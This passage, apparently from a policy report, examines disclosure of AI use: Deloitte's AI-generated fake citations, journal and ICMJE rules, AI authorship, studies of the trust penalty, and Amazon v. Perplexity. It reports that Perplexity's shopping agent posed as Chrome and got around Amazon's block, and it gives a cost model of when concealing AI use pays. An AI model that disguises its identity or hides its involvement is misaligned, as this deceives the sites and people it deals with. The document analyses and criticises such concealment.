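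Planting errors is the most direct test, because it measures the protection customers are supposed to get. The company could put the wrong refund in 20 drafts, stop the system from sending them, and count how many Brandt rejects.

The last row of the table adapts a proposal for academic work. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that authors' responsibility for a claim is merely nominal unless they can understand, justify and defend it, though they don't have to be able to produce the AI's result from scratch. Under the Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, journals may also ask authors for their prompts and the AI's outputs, which an editor could compare with the final text.

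In Brandt's case, the provider has the legal duty to ensure disclosure, but Brandt's employer decides how much time he gets to review messages. The provider could reduce this problem by designing the approval screen to keep the AI label on any message Brandt approves faster than a person could read it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, its system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. The work included checking the system's computer code against the law. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

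The department knew about some of the AI use. Deloitte had proposed using AI to make the review faster and better, and after an internal assessment the department agreed that a ChatGPT-based tool could help analyse the code. The department licensed the tool and ran it in its own cloud account.

But Deloitte's staff also used AI just before they issued the report. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said they had used ChatGPT and the firm's own platform, MyAssist, for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of a federal court case, and completing and formatting the citations. The employment department had not agreed to either use.

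The report, dated 4 July 2025, appeared on the department's website that month. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, told journalists that something was wrong with it, as Fortune (2025) reports. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors, which is among the emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released:

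- The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five different pages. Crawford herself had confirmed this.
- It cited a 2012 article by Carolyn Adams that apparently does not exist either.
- It gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney, and cited it in support of a principle of software design. The real article criticises excessive conditions on welfare payments.

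Fortune adds that the report contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The Carney citation is perhaps the most revealing error on the journalist's list. A wrong title could be a tired editor's mistake, but anyone who had looked at the article would have seen that it was about something else.

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff were trained in the responsible use of AI and had reviewed the AI's output, and that this review "corrected some errors" but missed others. Six weeks later its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the employment department. In her letter, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It is unclear whether the staff reviewed the citations carelessly or skipped part of the process. Either way, someone could have discovered that the books were missing by checking a library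 catalogue for a few minutes.

Deloitte and its client also disagreed about what the firm had disclosed. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary in the employment department, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had "at no point" attributed them to AI. Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed citations. Rishniw added that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte repaid the instalment, which was about 22% of the contract's value.

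A corrected report replaced the original in early October. Deloitte had revised the citations and the court summary after a second review under its chief risk officer, and said its findings and recommendations had not changed. It also added the code-analysis tool to the methods section, but its list of changes does not include a similar addition for the AI use that had caused the errors. A member of the public who read the new section could easily conclude that AI had only helped with the code.

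The case is a reason not to exempt "formatting" from disclosure or review. Mirończuk counts formatting as routine because it doesn't ordinarily affect an author's judgement, and Deloitte's staff seem to have thought the same. But whoever completes a citation is claiming that the source exists and supports the sentence. The AI also contributed very late, when people are least likely to reread the whole text. The Commission's rule on changes after sign-off addresses a similar danger.

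In Europe, Deloitte might not have had to label the report on delivery, because the Commission doesn't treat a consultant's advice to a client as published text. Once the client put such a report on a public website, the duty could apply, probably to the consultancy, since it had used the AI. Deloitte's review could hardly have qualified for the exception, which requires at least fact-checking.

### New contract terms for consultants

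The Australian government already had suitable contract terms while Deloitte was working on the report. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) describes clauses published on 17 March 2025 for services in which the seller may use AI. One clause, quoted in a commentary by DDG, requires the seller to notify the buyer and get written approval before using AI. But Deloitte's contract predated the clauses by three months, and the clauses were optional for government buyers.

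After the scandal, the Department of Finance changed the forms for its panel of approved consultancies, through which the employment department had hired Deloitte. As the Department of Finance explained to suppliers, a government body must now state whether it consents to AI. If it does, the consultancy has to describe which systems it will use, how and to what extent. The contract then requires the consultancy to:

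- use only the AI systems that the client has approved;
- check the quality of their output;
- keep detailed records of their use.

These terms are still in force in the July 2026 edition of the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide*, which also reminds officials that banning AI may make the work slower and more expensive. Most central government bodies must use the panel to hire management consultants.

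Reform of the government's general contracts has been slower. The Department of Finance's *AI in Government* (2026) reports that in February officials expected to finish a clause by the end of March that would make consultants fully responsible for their work, whether or not they used AI. The department's *APS AI Plan* (2026) records that they were still working on the contracts in May. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that in December the department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers.

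The panel's terms are stronger than the European exception because they require disclosure, review and records together. If a consultancy's review fails, the client can ask for the records and find out why. But the terms require disclosure only to the client, even when the client publishes the report.

### Why medical editors require both

The ICMJE also refuses to let review replace disclosure. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its *Recommendations* in January. The part for authors, ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, contains these rules:

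- Authors should tell the journal at submission whether they used AI, and describe how in both the cover letter and the article.
- They should not list an AI as an author, because it cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality.
- They remain responsible for everything the AI contributed, and should carefully review and edit it.
- They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source.
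- If they don't disclose their use of AI, the journal may have to take corrective action, and in some circumstances may treat the silence as misconduct.

The introduction to ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* extends the disclosure duty to peer reviewers and editors, who should also say which tool they used and for what purpose.

A doctor who checks every sentence of an AI-drafted article must therefore still disclose the AI, while a newspaper editor in Europe who does the same need not. The Australian Department of Finance takes a similar position to the ICMJE with its own staff. According to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*, staff must disclose AI content that no subject-matter expert has reviewed. Even after expert review, they must disclose it if it significantly influences a decision or could pass for human work.

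The ICMJE's approach has the advantage of not relying on the author to judge whether the review was adequate. Deloitte's staff presumably believed they had checked enough. If they had disclosed that an AI completed the citations, the client would have known to check those first. A medical editor can use a disclosure the same way, by asking for the prompts or checking the references.

The European approach gives publishers a reason to review AI-assisted text. If they had to label every text that an AI had touched, careful and careless publishers would use the same label, and readers couldn't tell from it which texts a person had checked. Mirończuk similarly criticizes disclosure rules because stating which model an author used doesn't establish whether the author understood the result.

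Both approaches are reasonable in their own settings, because a journal editor can follow up a disclosure and an ordinary newspaper reader can't. But the journals' rules have a serious compliance problem. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu, which found that about 70% of journals had policies on AI but only about 0.1% of the articles examined from 2023 onwards disclosed its use. The share had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, before the ICMJE added its new section.

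### Who signs a proof

OpenAI has published at least one mathematics paper with "OpenAI" as its only named author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) discusses the paper, which is about the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, explained that the whole company had contributed and that it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the AI and checked the proof at the end.

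A group of physicists came closer to naming the AI itself as an author. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a February 2026 paper by four physicists and Kevin Weil, a product manager at OpenAI, who appeared as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT.

A byline that names an AI is AI disclosure, because readers learn that an AI did the work. A company byline such as "OpenAI" is closer to principal disclosure. Readers learn who is responsible for the work but must infer how much of it an AI did.

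The best reason to name the AI is that it makes the credit accurate. If an AI found a proof and a mathematician merely typed the question, a byline with only the mathematician's name would make the mathematician a guest author. For this reason, some mathematicians refused to sign the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reports their view that an AI that has produced a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. The blog supports the Declaration's position as a political choice and denies that it follows from a universal concept of an author.

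AI is usually excluded from authorship because it can't answer for a paper. The philosopher Levy, whom Mirończuk discusses, objects that in large collaborations, often no human can answer for the whole paper either. Mirończuk replies that each author only has to answer for their own part, and that an AI can't do even this because it can't understand or defend its claims. This second point is becoming harder to maintain now that AI systems can explain a proof step by step and repair a gap when someone points it out. Mirończuk's other argument, that an AI can't bear responsibility, is stronger. An AI can correct an error when asked, but it has no career or money to lose if the error goes uncorrected.

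A company can bear responsibility, since it can issue a correction and will probably still exist when a reader finds the mistake. A company byline would also have improved many of the drug companies' articles, which named Wyeth or Merck only as a source of "support", if at all. But with a company byline, no named person vouches for having understood the proof. OpenAI has acknowledged concerns about attribution and about who is accountable for the correctness of AI-assisted results, according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*.

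This weakness matters less in mathematics than in medicine. A proof contains its own evidence, so a competent reader or proof-checking software can verify it without trusting whoever signed it. The reader of a clinical trial can't examine the patients or see which results the sponsor left out. Medical journals therefore have good reason to keep requiring a human author who can answer questions about the data, even when an AI wrote most of the article.

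## The cost of disclosing and why people hide AI use

Medical journals now require authors to disclose their use of AI, but very few articles contain a disclosure. Many influencers likewise don't disclose payments. One explanation is that people who disclose lose trust, business or access (the disclosure penalty), while people who stay silent lose nothing until somebody finds out.

### When concealment pays

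A person who weighs only the consequences will conceal AI use when

D > p × L

- D is the cost of disclosing, such as a worse price or a lost client.
- p is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the recipient finds out about concealed AI use.
- L is the total loss if that happens, including any fine.

Suppose Keller expects the bakeries' buyer to bargain harder against an AI agent, so that disclosing it would cost her company €3,000. If the buyer found out later, the bakeries would cancel orders worth €20,000 in profit. She thinks the chance of discovery is 5%, so the expected loss from concealment is €1,000 and she says nothing. The first row of the table shows this case, and each of the other rows changes one term. All the numbers are illustrative.

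| Situation | D | p | L | p × L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller's starting point | €3,000 | 5% | €20,000 | €1,000 | Conceal |
| Buyers get better at spotting agents | €3,000 | 20% | €20,000 | €4,000 | Disclose |
| The law adds a fine of €50,000 | €3,000 | 5% | €70,000 | €3,500 | Disclose |
| Buyers mind disclosed agents less | €800 | 5% | €20,000 | €1,000 | Disclose |

When detection is rare, a fine has to be very large to deter concealment. In this example, any fine below €40,000 would leave Keller better off concealing the agent. The maximum of $2,500 under California's bot law would be far too small.

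The chance of detection also grows with every email. If each one gives the buyer an independent 1% chance of noticing, the total risk is about 5% after five emails and about 18% after twenty, which is high enough that Keller should disclose.

The inequality leaves out conscience. People also act on their estimates of p and L, which may be wrong. Keller's losses may also differ from her employer's. If she earns a bonus on this contract and changes jobs before the bakeries learn about the agent, the company bears most of L and she has even less reason to disclose.

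### Lost trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) measured the loss of trust in 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma*. Participants consistently placed less trust in professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds that disclosed using AI than in those that said nothing. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when the professor disclosed grading with AI, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

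Schilke and Reimann explain this penalty as a loss of legitimacy, because people have a sense of how a professor or a designer ought to work, and using AI seems to depart from it. Rewording the disclosure didn't remove the penalty, and it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The penalty was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

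They also tested what happens when a third party exposes the AI use. Exposure reduced trust more than confession did, but that is a reason to confess only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as confession, people who conceal their AI use still lose less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. At Keller's 5%, exposure would have to reduce trust more than 20 times as much as confession for confessing to be the better choice.

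Most of these participants were judging strangers in a single described situation, so the experiments can't show how a long-standing customer would react. But Dvorak and colleagues found a similar effect in economic games played for real money, where fewer players trusted a partner who used ChatGPT. The penalty also varies with the person disclosing. Reviewing earlier research in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators penalise novices more than established professionals, who can sometimes present their use of AI as a mark of sophistication. If so, disclosure does the most harm to people who have no established reputation.

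### Silence at work

Surveys of employees suggest that concealment is common. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), and 57% of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own. In Slack's *Workforce Index* (2024), 48% of desk workers said they would be uncomfortable telling their manager that they had used AI for common tasks, mostly because they worried that it was cheating or that they would look lazy or less competent. Attitudes may have relaxed since these surveys.

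Hwang and colleagues looked more closely at freelancers, who depend on clients' ratings and have no employer's policy to follow. They interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed another 100 and surveyed 145 clients. The interviews produced five approaches to disclosure:

| Approach | Share of the 41 freelancers |
|---|---|
| Disclose only if the client asks | 39% |
| Disclose, but stress that AI was only a helper | 22% |
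| Decide case by case | 20% |
| Disclose openly from the start | 12% |
| Never disclose | 7% |

In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would.

Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers surveyed believed that clients could tell most of the time when someone had used AI, so they thought p was high. (Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence at 3.1 out of 5.) A high p should encourage disclosure, but the freelancers thought L was low because they assumed that a client who could see the AI use and didn't object had accepted it. Most of them kept quiet because they found the subject awkward to raise, not because they were afraid. One compared it to discussing with a boss which software to use for email.

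Some did see a risk that a client would cancel the contract or demand a refund, and they expected to lose any dispute. They kept quiet anyway because clients who strongly opposed AI seemed rare and working without it meant falling behind. None of them described an open conflict with a client over AI.

Hwang and colleagues then showed 100 other freelancers policies that clients had written. Clients who banned AI wanted to hear about any violation, but freelancers often took the ban as a reason to stay silent, since disclosing would only confirm their misconduct. A ban makes confessing about as harmful to the freelancer as being caught, so D in the inequality is roughly equal to L, and concealing is the better choice unless exposure is certain. Freelancers were more willing to disclose when policies encouraged AI, but most clients with permissive policies thought disclosure was unnecessary.

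### Websites that refuse declared agents

An AI agent that reads websites can lose access by identifying itself. Every browser or agent sends a site a short text, called a user-agent string, that is meant to identify the sender. The sender can write anything in it, so an AI agent can call itself "ChatGPT-User" or claim to be Chrome.

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured the cost of an honest string in October 2026. They started from a list of the 10,000 most popular web domains, from which they obtained usable results for 4,705 distinct sites. Their test worked like this:

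1. The software loaded a page as Chrome.
2. It loaded the same page under 15 other names in random order, changing only the user-agent string.
3. It loaded the page as Chrome twice more, once at a random point among the other visits and once at the end.
4. It counted a refusal only if all three Chrome visits had succeeded.

Pages change and connections fail for ordinary reasons, so without the repeated Chrome visits, a random fault could look like discrimination against AI.

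| Declared name | Share of sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox, an ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data | 26.2% |

About one site in five refused an agent that identified itself as AI while fetching a page for a user. When the same software used Chrome's name instead, 61% of the refusals it had received under AI names disappeared. This gives developers a strong reason to disguise their agents as Chrome, and some agents in Staufer and colleagues' index are disguised this way.

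However, most of the sites that refused Chen and colleagues' imitation of Anthropic's page-fetching service were apparently rejecting an unproven claim to be Claude, and would have admitted the real service. When the researchers asked the real service, which connects from addresses that Anthropic publishes, to load 180 of the pages that had refused the imitation, it loaded 77% of them. Sites also refused software that falsely called itself Google's search crawler about as often as they refused the imitation (21.6%), so hostility to AI wasn't the only reason for the refusals.

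The one-in-five figure is therefore probably too high for Anthropic's own service. It is more realistic for a small developer who honestly declares an agent but can't prove it. Less popular sites also refused the three user-directed agents less often, at rates of roughly 8% to 11%.

Users seldom learn that a site has refused their agent. In 88% of the cases where sites refused user-directed agents, the site's published instructions for bots did not exclude the agent, so it had no warning. When Chen and colleagues gave AI models the refusal notice in place of the page, the models' answers nearly always changed materially. A traveller whose honest agent can't open a hotel's website may get a worse recommendation and never know why.

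### Amazon v. Perplexity

A developer has the strongest incentive to hide its agent when a site has already decided to refuse it. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeyed both rules could not have bought anything. The law firm Ropes & Gray says Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

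In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) gives Amazon's version of the events before the lawsuit. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few of its own Amazon accounts, and agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet agent in its store, presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

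Kaba's letter of 31 October demanded that Perplexity stop disguising the agent. He argued that Amazon needs to recognise agents to monitor them, protect customers' data and prevent bad purchases, such as when an agent misses the best price. Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025) reports that Perplexity publicly called the demand bullying and said Amazon cared more about showing advertisements and upselling than about its customers. It adds that Amazon was working on similar shopping tools. Both companies may well be right, since a shop can have real security concerns and also want to keep out a competitor.

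Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) describes the complaint as partly about Perplexity's failure to disclose that an agent was shopping for a human. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law against breaking and entering.

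On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case. She thought the question was close, but found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required Perplexity to delete the customer data they had collected there. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on 17 March that two appeals judges had suspended the order, which never took effect.

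The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then vacated the injunction on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and accessing a computer means gaining entry to it.
2. "Whoever" refers to a person, and the assistant is a tool.
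3. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon.
4. The customer therefore accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help, and Perplexity does not.

The court added that because the CFAA is also a criminal law, judges should resolve any ambiguity against liability. Otherwise, customers might become criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court reasoned that customers who choose the assistant would blame it for a poor shopping experience.

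The decision is narrow and concerns a preliminary injunction, so the case continues. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, because it had already found that Perplexity didn't access the site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says that a company with more control over its agent, or whose servers contact the website directly, might still be liable. Amazon can also enforce its terms of service. *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers that they can still bring contract and tort claims.

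The digital rights group EFF, whose brief the court cited, welcomed the ruling because large companies often use the CFAA to intimidate the makers of useful tools. The law professor Eric Goldman is more ambivalent. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), he warns that Amazon might pursue users if they are the ones who enter the site. He also sees no easy policy answer, because websites need some legal power to exclude hostile visitors but tend to claim more than they should.

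The court decided that a hacking law probably doesn't apply to Perplexity, and its reasoning would have been the same had the assistant identified itself. It did not approve of disguising an agent, but its decision gives developers a reason to route traffic through the customer's computer and no reason to be open about it. Amazon recognised Comet within weeks, so p was close to 1. Perplexity was still better off hiding the agent, because it would have lost its service on Amazon by disclosing, and being caught has so far led mainly to a lawsuit.

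L could still rise, even though the Ninth Circuit turned down another request from Amazon on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how the assistant connects to Amazon, the accusation could undermine the third step of the court's reasoning. Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

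### When disclosure makes conduct worse

Making disclosure easier has its own danger, because people may behave worse once they have disclosed. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) demonstrated this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. A guesser saw a jar briefly from a distance and estimated how much money it held, after an adviser who could examine it more closely suggested a value. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, while others earned more if the guess was high. Some guessers paired with the second kind of adviser were told about this conflict of interest.

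| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure led the conflicted advisers to raise their estimates by roughly another $4. The guessers discounted the advice more heavily once they knew of the conflict, but not by enough, so they earned less and the advisers earned more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and may also feel that having warned the listener entitles them to be less honest.

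Later experiments qualify this result. The advisers in the coin experiment could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept one, and those who would have to disclose a conflict avoided it more often. Professional norms also matter, as Sah (2019) found that disclosure could make advice less biased in settings where advisers believed that the client's interests came first.

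Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who were told of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser or when people could decide in private.

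These experiments concern financial conflicts, so they apply most directly to the Lisbon hotel's commission. A provider that can choose whether to take commissions might stop taking them if it had to disclose them, but if commissions are its only income, it might disclose them and then push the hotel harder. The danger for AI disclosure is less certain, but Keller might decide that a "written by an AI agent" label excuses her from checking what the agent promises.

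### Making disclosure cheaper

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from a particular penalty if they meet certain conditions. California's bot law contains one, since a person who clearly discloses a bot isn't liable under it. A client could create another by promising to pay freelancers even if they disclose some unapproved AI use. This would address the problem with bans, because freelancers who admitted using AI would no longer be penalized as much as those who were caught.

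A safe harbour can remove a fine or a contractual penalty, but it can't make anyone trust the discloser. It should protect the use of AI and leave people fully responsible for the result. If it also protected Keller from liability for her agent's false statements, it would encourage the behaviour that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found.

Hwang and colleagues propose a "disclosure ladder" for freelancers, in which the duty to disclose grows with the AI's contribution. Minor help would need no disclosure, a supporting role would need a short note, a substantial contribution would need a summary of the process, and full automation might need approval in advance. This would spare people the penalty for disclosing trivial uses. But freelancers and clients disagree about what is trivial. Freelancers counted drafting emails as minor, while clients considered it major if the email went to a customer.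 The ladder would need concrete examples, or people would classify their own work as minor help.

For access to websites, the most direct remedy is a duty not to discriminate against agents that identify themselves. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compare three arrangements in an economic model. If platforms can refuse any agent, users and developers invest too little in useful ones, because a platform can shut them out later. But if users have an unconditional right to send agents, developers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation", under which a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but the agent would need the user's revocable permission, records that others can audit, and adequate security. The AI AGENT Act's access duties are similar.

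The argument is sound within its limits, but Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate a theory rather than estimate what would happen at Amazon. The duty would also be hard to enforce. A shop could admit a certified agent and then serve it slowly, or cite a security concern that outsiders cannot assess. Large developers could also afford certification more easily than small ones.

Many websites may not need such a duty. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that most would admit an agent that could prove its identity. The duty matters mainly for sites like Amazon, which recognise the agent and refuse it anyway. It would not help Keller, because no law can sensibly forbid a buyer from bargaining harder with software.

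A universal rule would help people like Keller more. If she alone discloses, the bakeries can turn to a competitor that uses an agent and keeps quiet about it. Requiring every supplier to disclose would remove that competitor's advantage and lower D, though not to zero. Schilke and Reimann found that even mandatory disclosure reduces trust, and a supplier whose staff write their own emails would still look better. But that supplier would be offering something the buyer values and could fairly win the contract.

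The European Union's rule binds providers, so disclosure is built into the product and no individual salesperson has to go first. But like most universal rules, it helps honest people only if others comply too. If Keller's competitors can delete the label without much risk, the rule makes her position worse, because buyers will assume that an email without a label comes from a person.

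## Finding concealed use: declarations, records and agent identifiers

A duty to disclose AI use has little effect if nobody can find out who ignores it. The bakeries' buyer could ask Keller whether she used an AI, look for signs of one in her emails, or check a record that she can't easily alter. There is more evidence on asking than on the other two methods, because medical journals and computer science conferences already ask authors about AI.

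### What authors declare

He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had AI policies, nearly all of which required disclosure of AI use. Yet of the 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards whose full text they examined, only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed it. For early 2025, He and Bu estimated that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

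The 0.1% probably understates how many authors disclosed their AI use. He and Bu looked for statements in the methods and acknowledgements, so they would have missed an author who told the editor only in a cover letter. But they found that AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, and roughly two-thirds of journals had one, so the policies don't seem to have persuaded many people to disclose. He and Bu are a little more hopeful, because the disclosure rate was rising, though from a very low start.

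Journals that ask every author about AI use get more declarations. The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and a dozen other medical journals, has required authors to answer a question about AI since 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts up to May 2025. The monthly share rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. A later count, in a news report that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted, puts the share at 3.3% of about 105,000 manuscripts up to October 2025.

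The BMJ Group has required authors to disclose and describe their use of AI since April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* that 1,431 of 25,114 manuscripts (5.7%) did so in the first months of the policy. The version they published in *JAMA*, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), contrasts this with earlier studies that put AI use at between 28% and 76%. Part of the gap does not come from concealment, because surveys ask researchers whether they use AI at all, while a declaration covers one manuscript. However, the average manuscript had more than eight authors, any of whom might have used AI, so considerable use very probably went undeclared.

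Computer scientists declare far more. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found a disclosure statement in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of those accepted by EMNLP in 2025. Both are large AI conferences.

| Venue | How it asks | Papers counted | Share with a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, from 2023 | Most want a statement in the article | Published | about 0.1% |
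| JAMA Network, to October 2025 | Every author must answer a question at submission | Submitted | 3.3% |
| BMJ Group, April to November 2024 | Every author must disclose and describe AI use at submission | Submitted | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025 | Authors can use the paper itself or a submission checklist | Accepted | 40% |
| ICLR 2026 | The conference encourages a separate section in the paper | Submitted | 64% |

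These figures can't be used to rank the venues by honesty, because the conference papers are more recent and their authors work on AI and are probably less embarrassed about using it. How each venue asked can't explain the whole difference either, since ICLR only encouraged a statement and received far more of them than the journals that required an answer.

### More declarations, not necessarily more information

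Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists which AI uses authors most need to disclose. On a scale from 1 to 5, generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability scored near the bottom. But 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing, and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. This may be because most authors use AI for editing, or because they disclose the uses nobody minds and leave out the rest. We can't tell which from the statements alone.

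In 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common, the authors declared in identical words that an AI had polished the language but had no part in the ideas or experiments, and that they took full responsibility. The statement may be true of all 95 papers, since people reasonably copy wording that works. But an editor learns nothing from it about any particular paper, because authors who relied heavily on AI could use it too. Most statements covered less than this one. In the survey, 71% of respondents expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones.

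Authors have several reasons to declare too little. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require disclosure of AI that "edits" a text but not of AI that checks its grammar, and that the line between the two is unclear. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, argues that a plain yes-or-no question has a similar problem because it puts a corrected comma and an AI-written analysis in the same category.

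Honest authors may also have forgotten what the AI contributed. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, describe an experiment in which people wrote partly with AI and a week later often couldn't correctly identify which ideas and sentences had been their own. Ahmetoglu and her co-authors built a form that asks authors about each possible use of AI in turn. In a trial with 31 academics, the form produced longer and more complete statements than the academics wrote unaided, and it didn't make them less comfortable about disclosing. However, the trial measured the statements' completeness rather than their accuracy.

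Meanwhile, journals have been tightening their rules. Under the JAMA Network's August 2026 guidance, authors who have to report AI use must give the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where they used it, according to RheumNow. JMIR (2023), a publisher of digital health journals, changed its policy in October 2026 to ask every author a dedicated question about AI use and publish the answer. In November, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) announced in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* that every paper in their two journals must carry an AI statement.

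Requiring authors to say whether they used AI works much like the written certifications that broadcasters collect, because authors can no longer hide AI use by saying nothing. The bakeries could do the same by asking every supplier, in the documents that open a negotiation, whether an AI agent will write its messages. Keller might still say no, but she would then have lied in writing to win a contract.

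### Inference from the output

Someone who doubts a declaration can look for signs of AI in the text, usually with detection software. The usefulness of this check depends on how common AI messages are, as well as on the software. Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages and AI agents wrote 5% of them. Suppose also, for illustration, that its detector flags 90% of AI messages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones.

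1. AI agents wrote 500 messages. The detector flags 450 of them and misses 50.
2. People wrote the other 9,500. The detector flags 190 of them.
3. The company now has 640 flagged messages, and people wrote 190 of these.

About 30% of the accusations would therefore be false, although the detector is right about 98% of human messages. In general, if *b* is the share of messages that AI wrote, *s* the share of these that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human messages that it wrongly flags, then

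share of accusations that are false = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*]

| AI's share of messages | Human messages wrongly flagged | Total flagged | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 640 | 30% |
| 5% | 1% | 545 | 17% |
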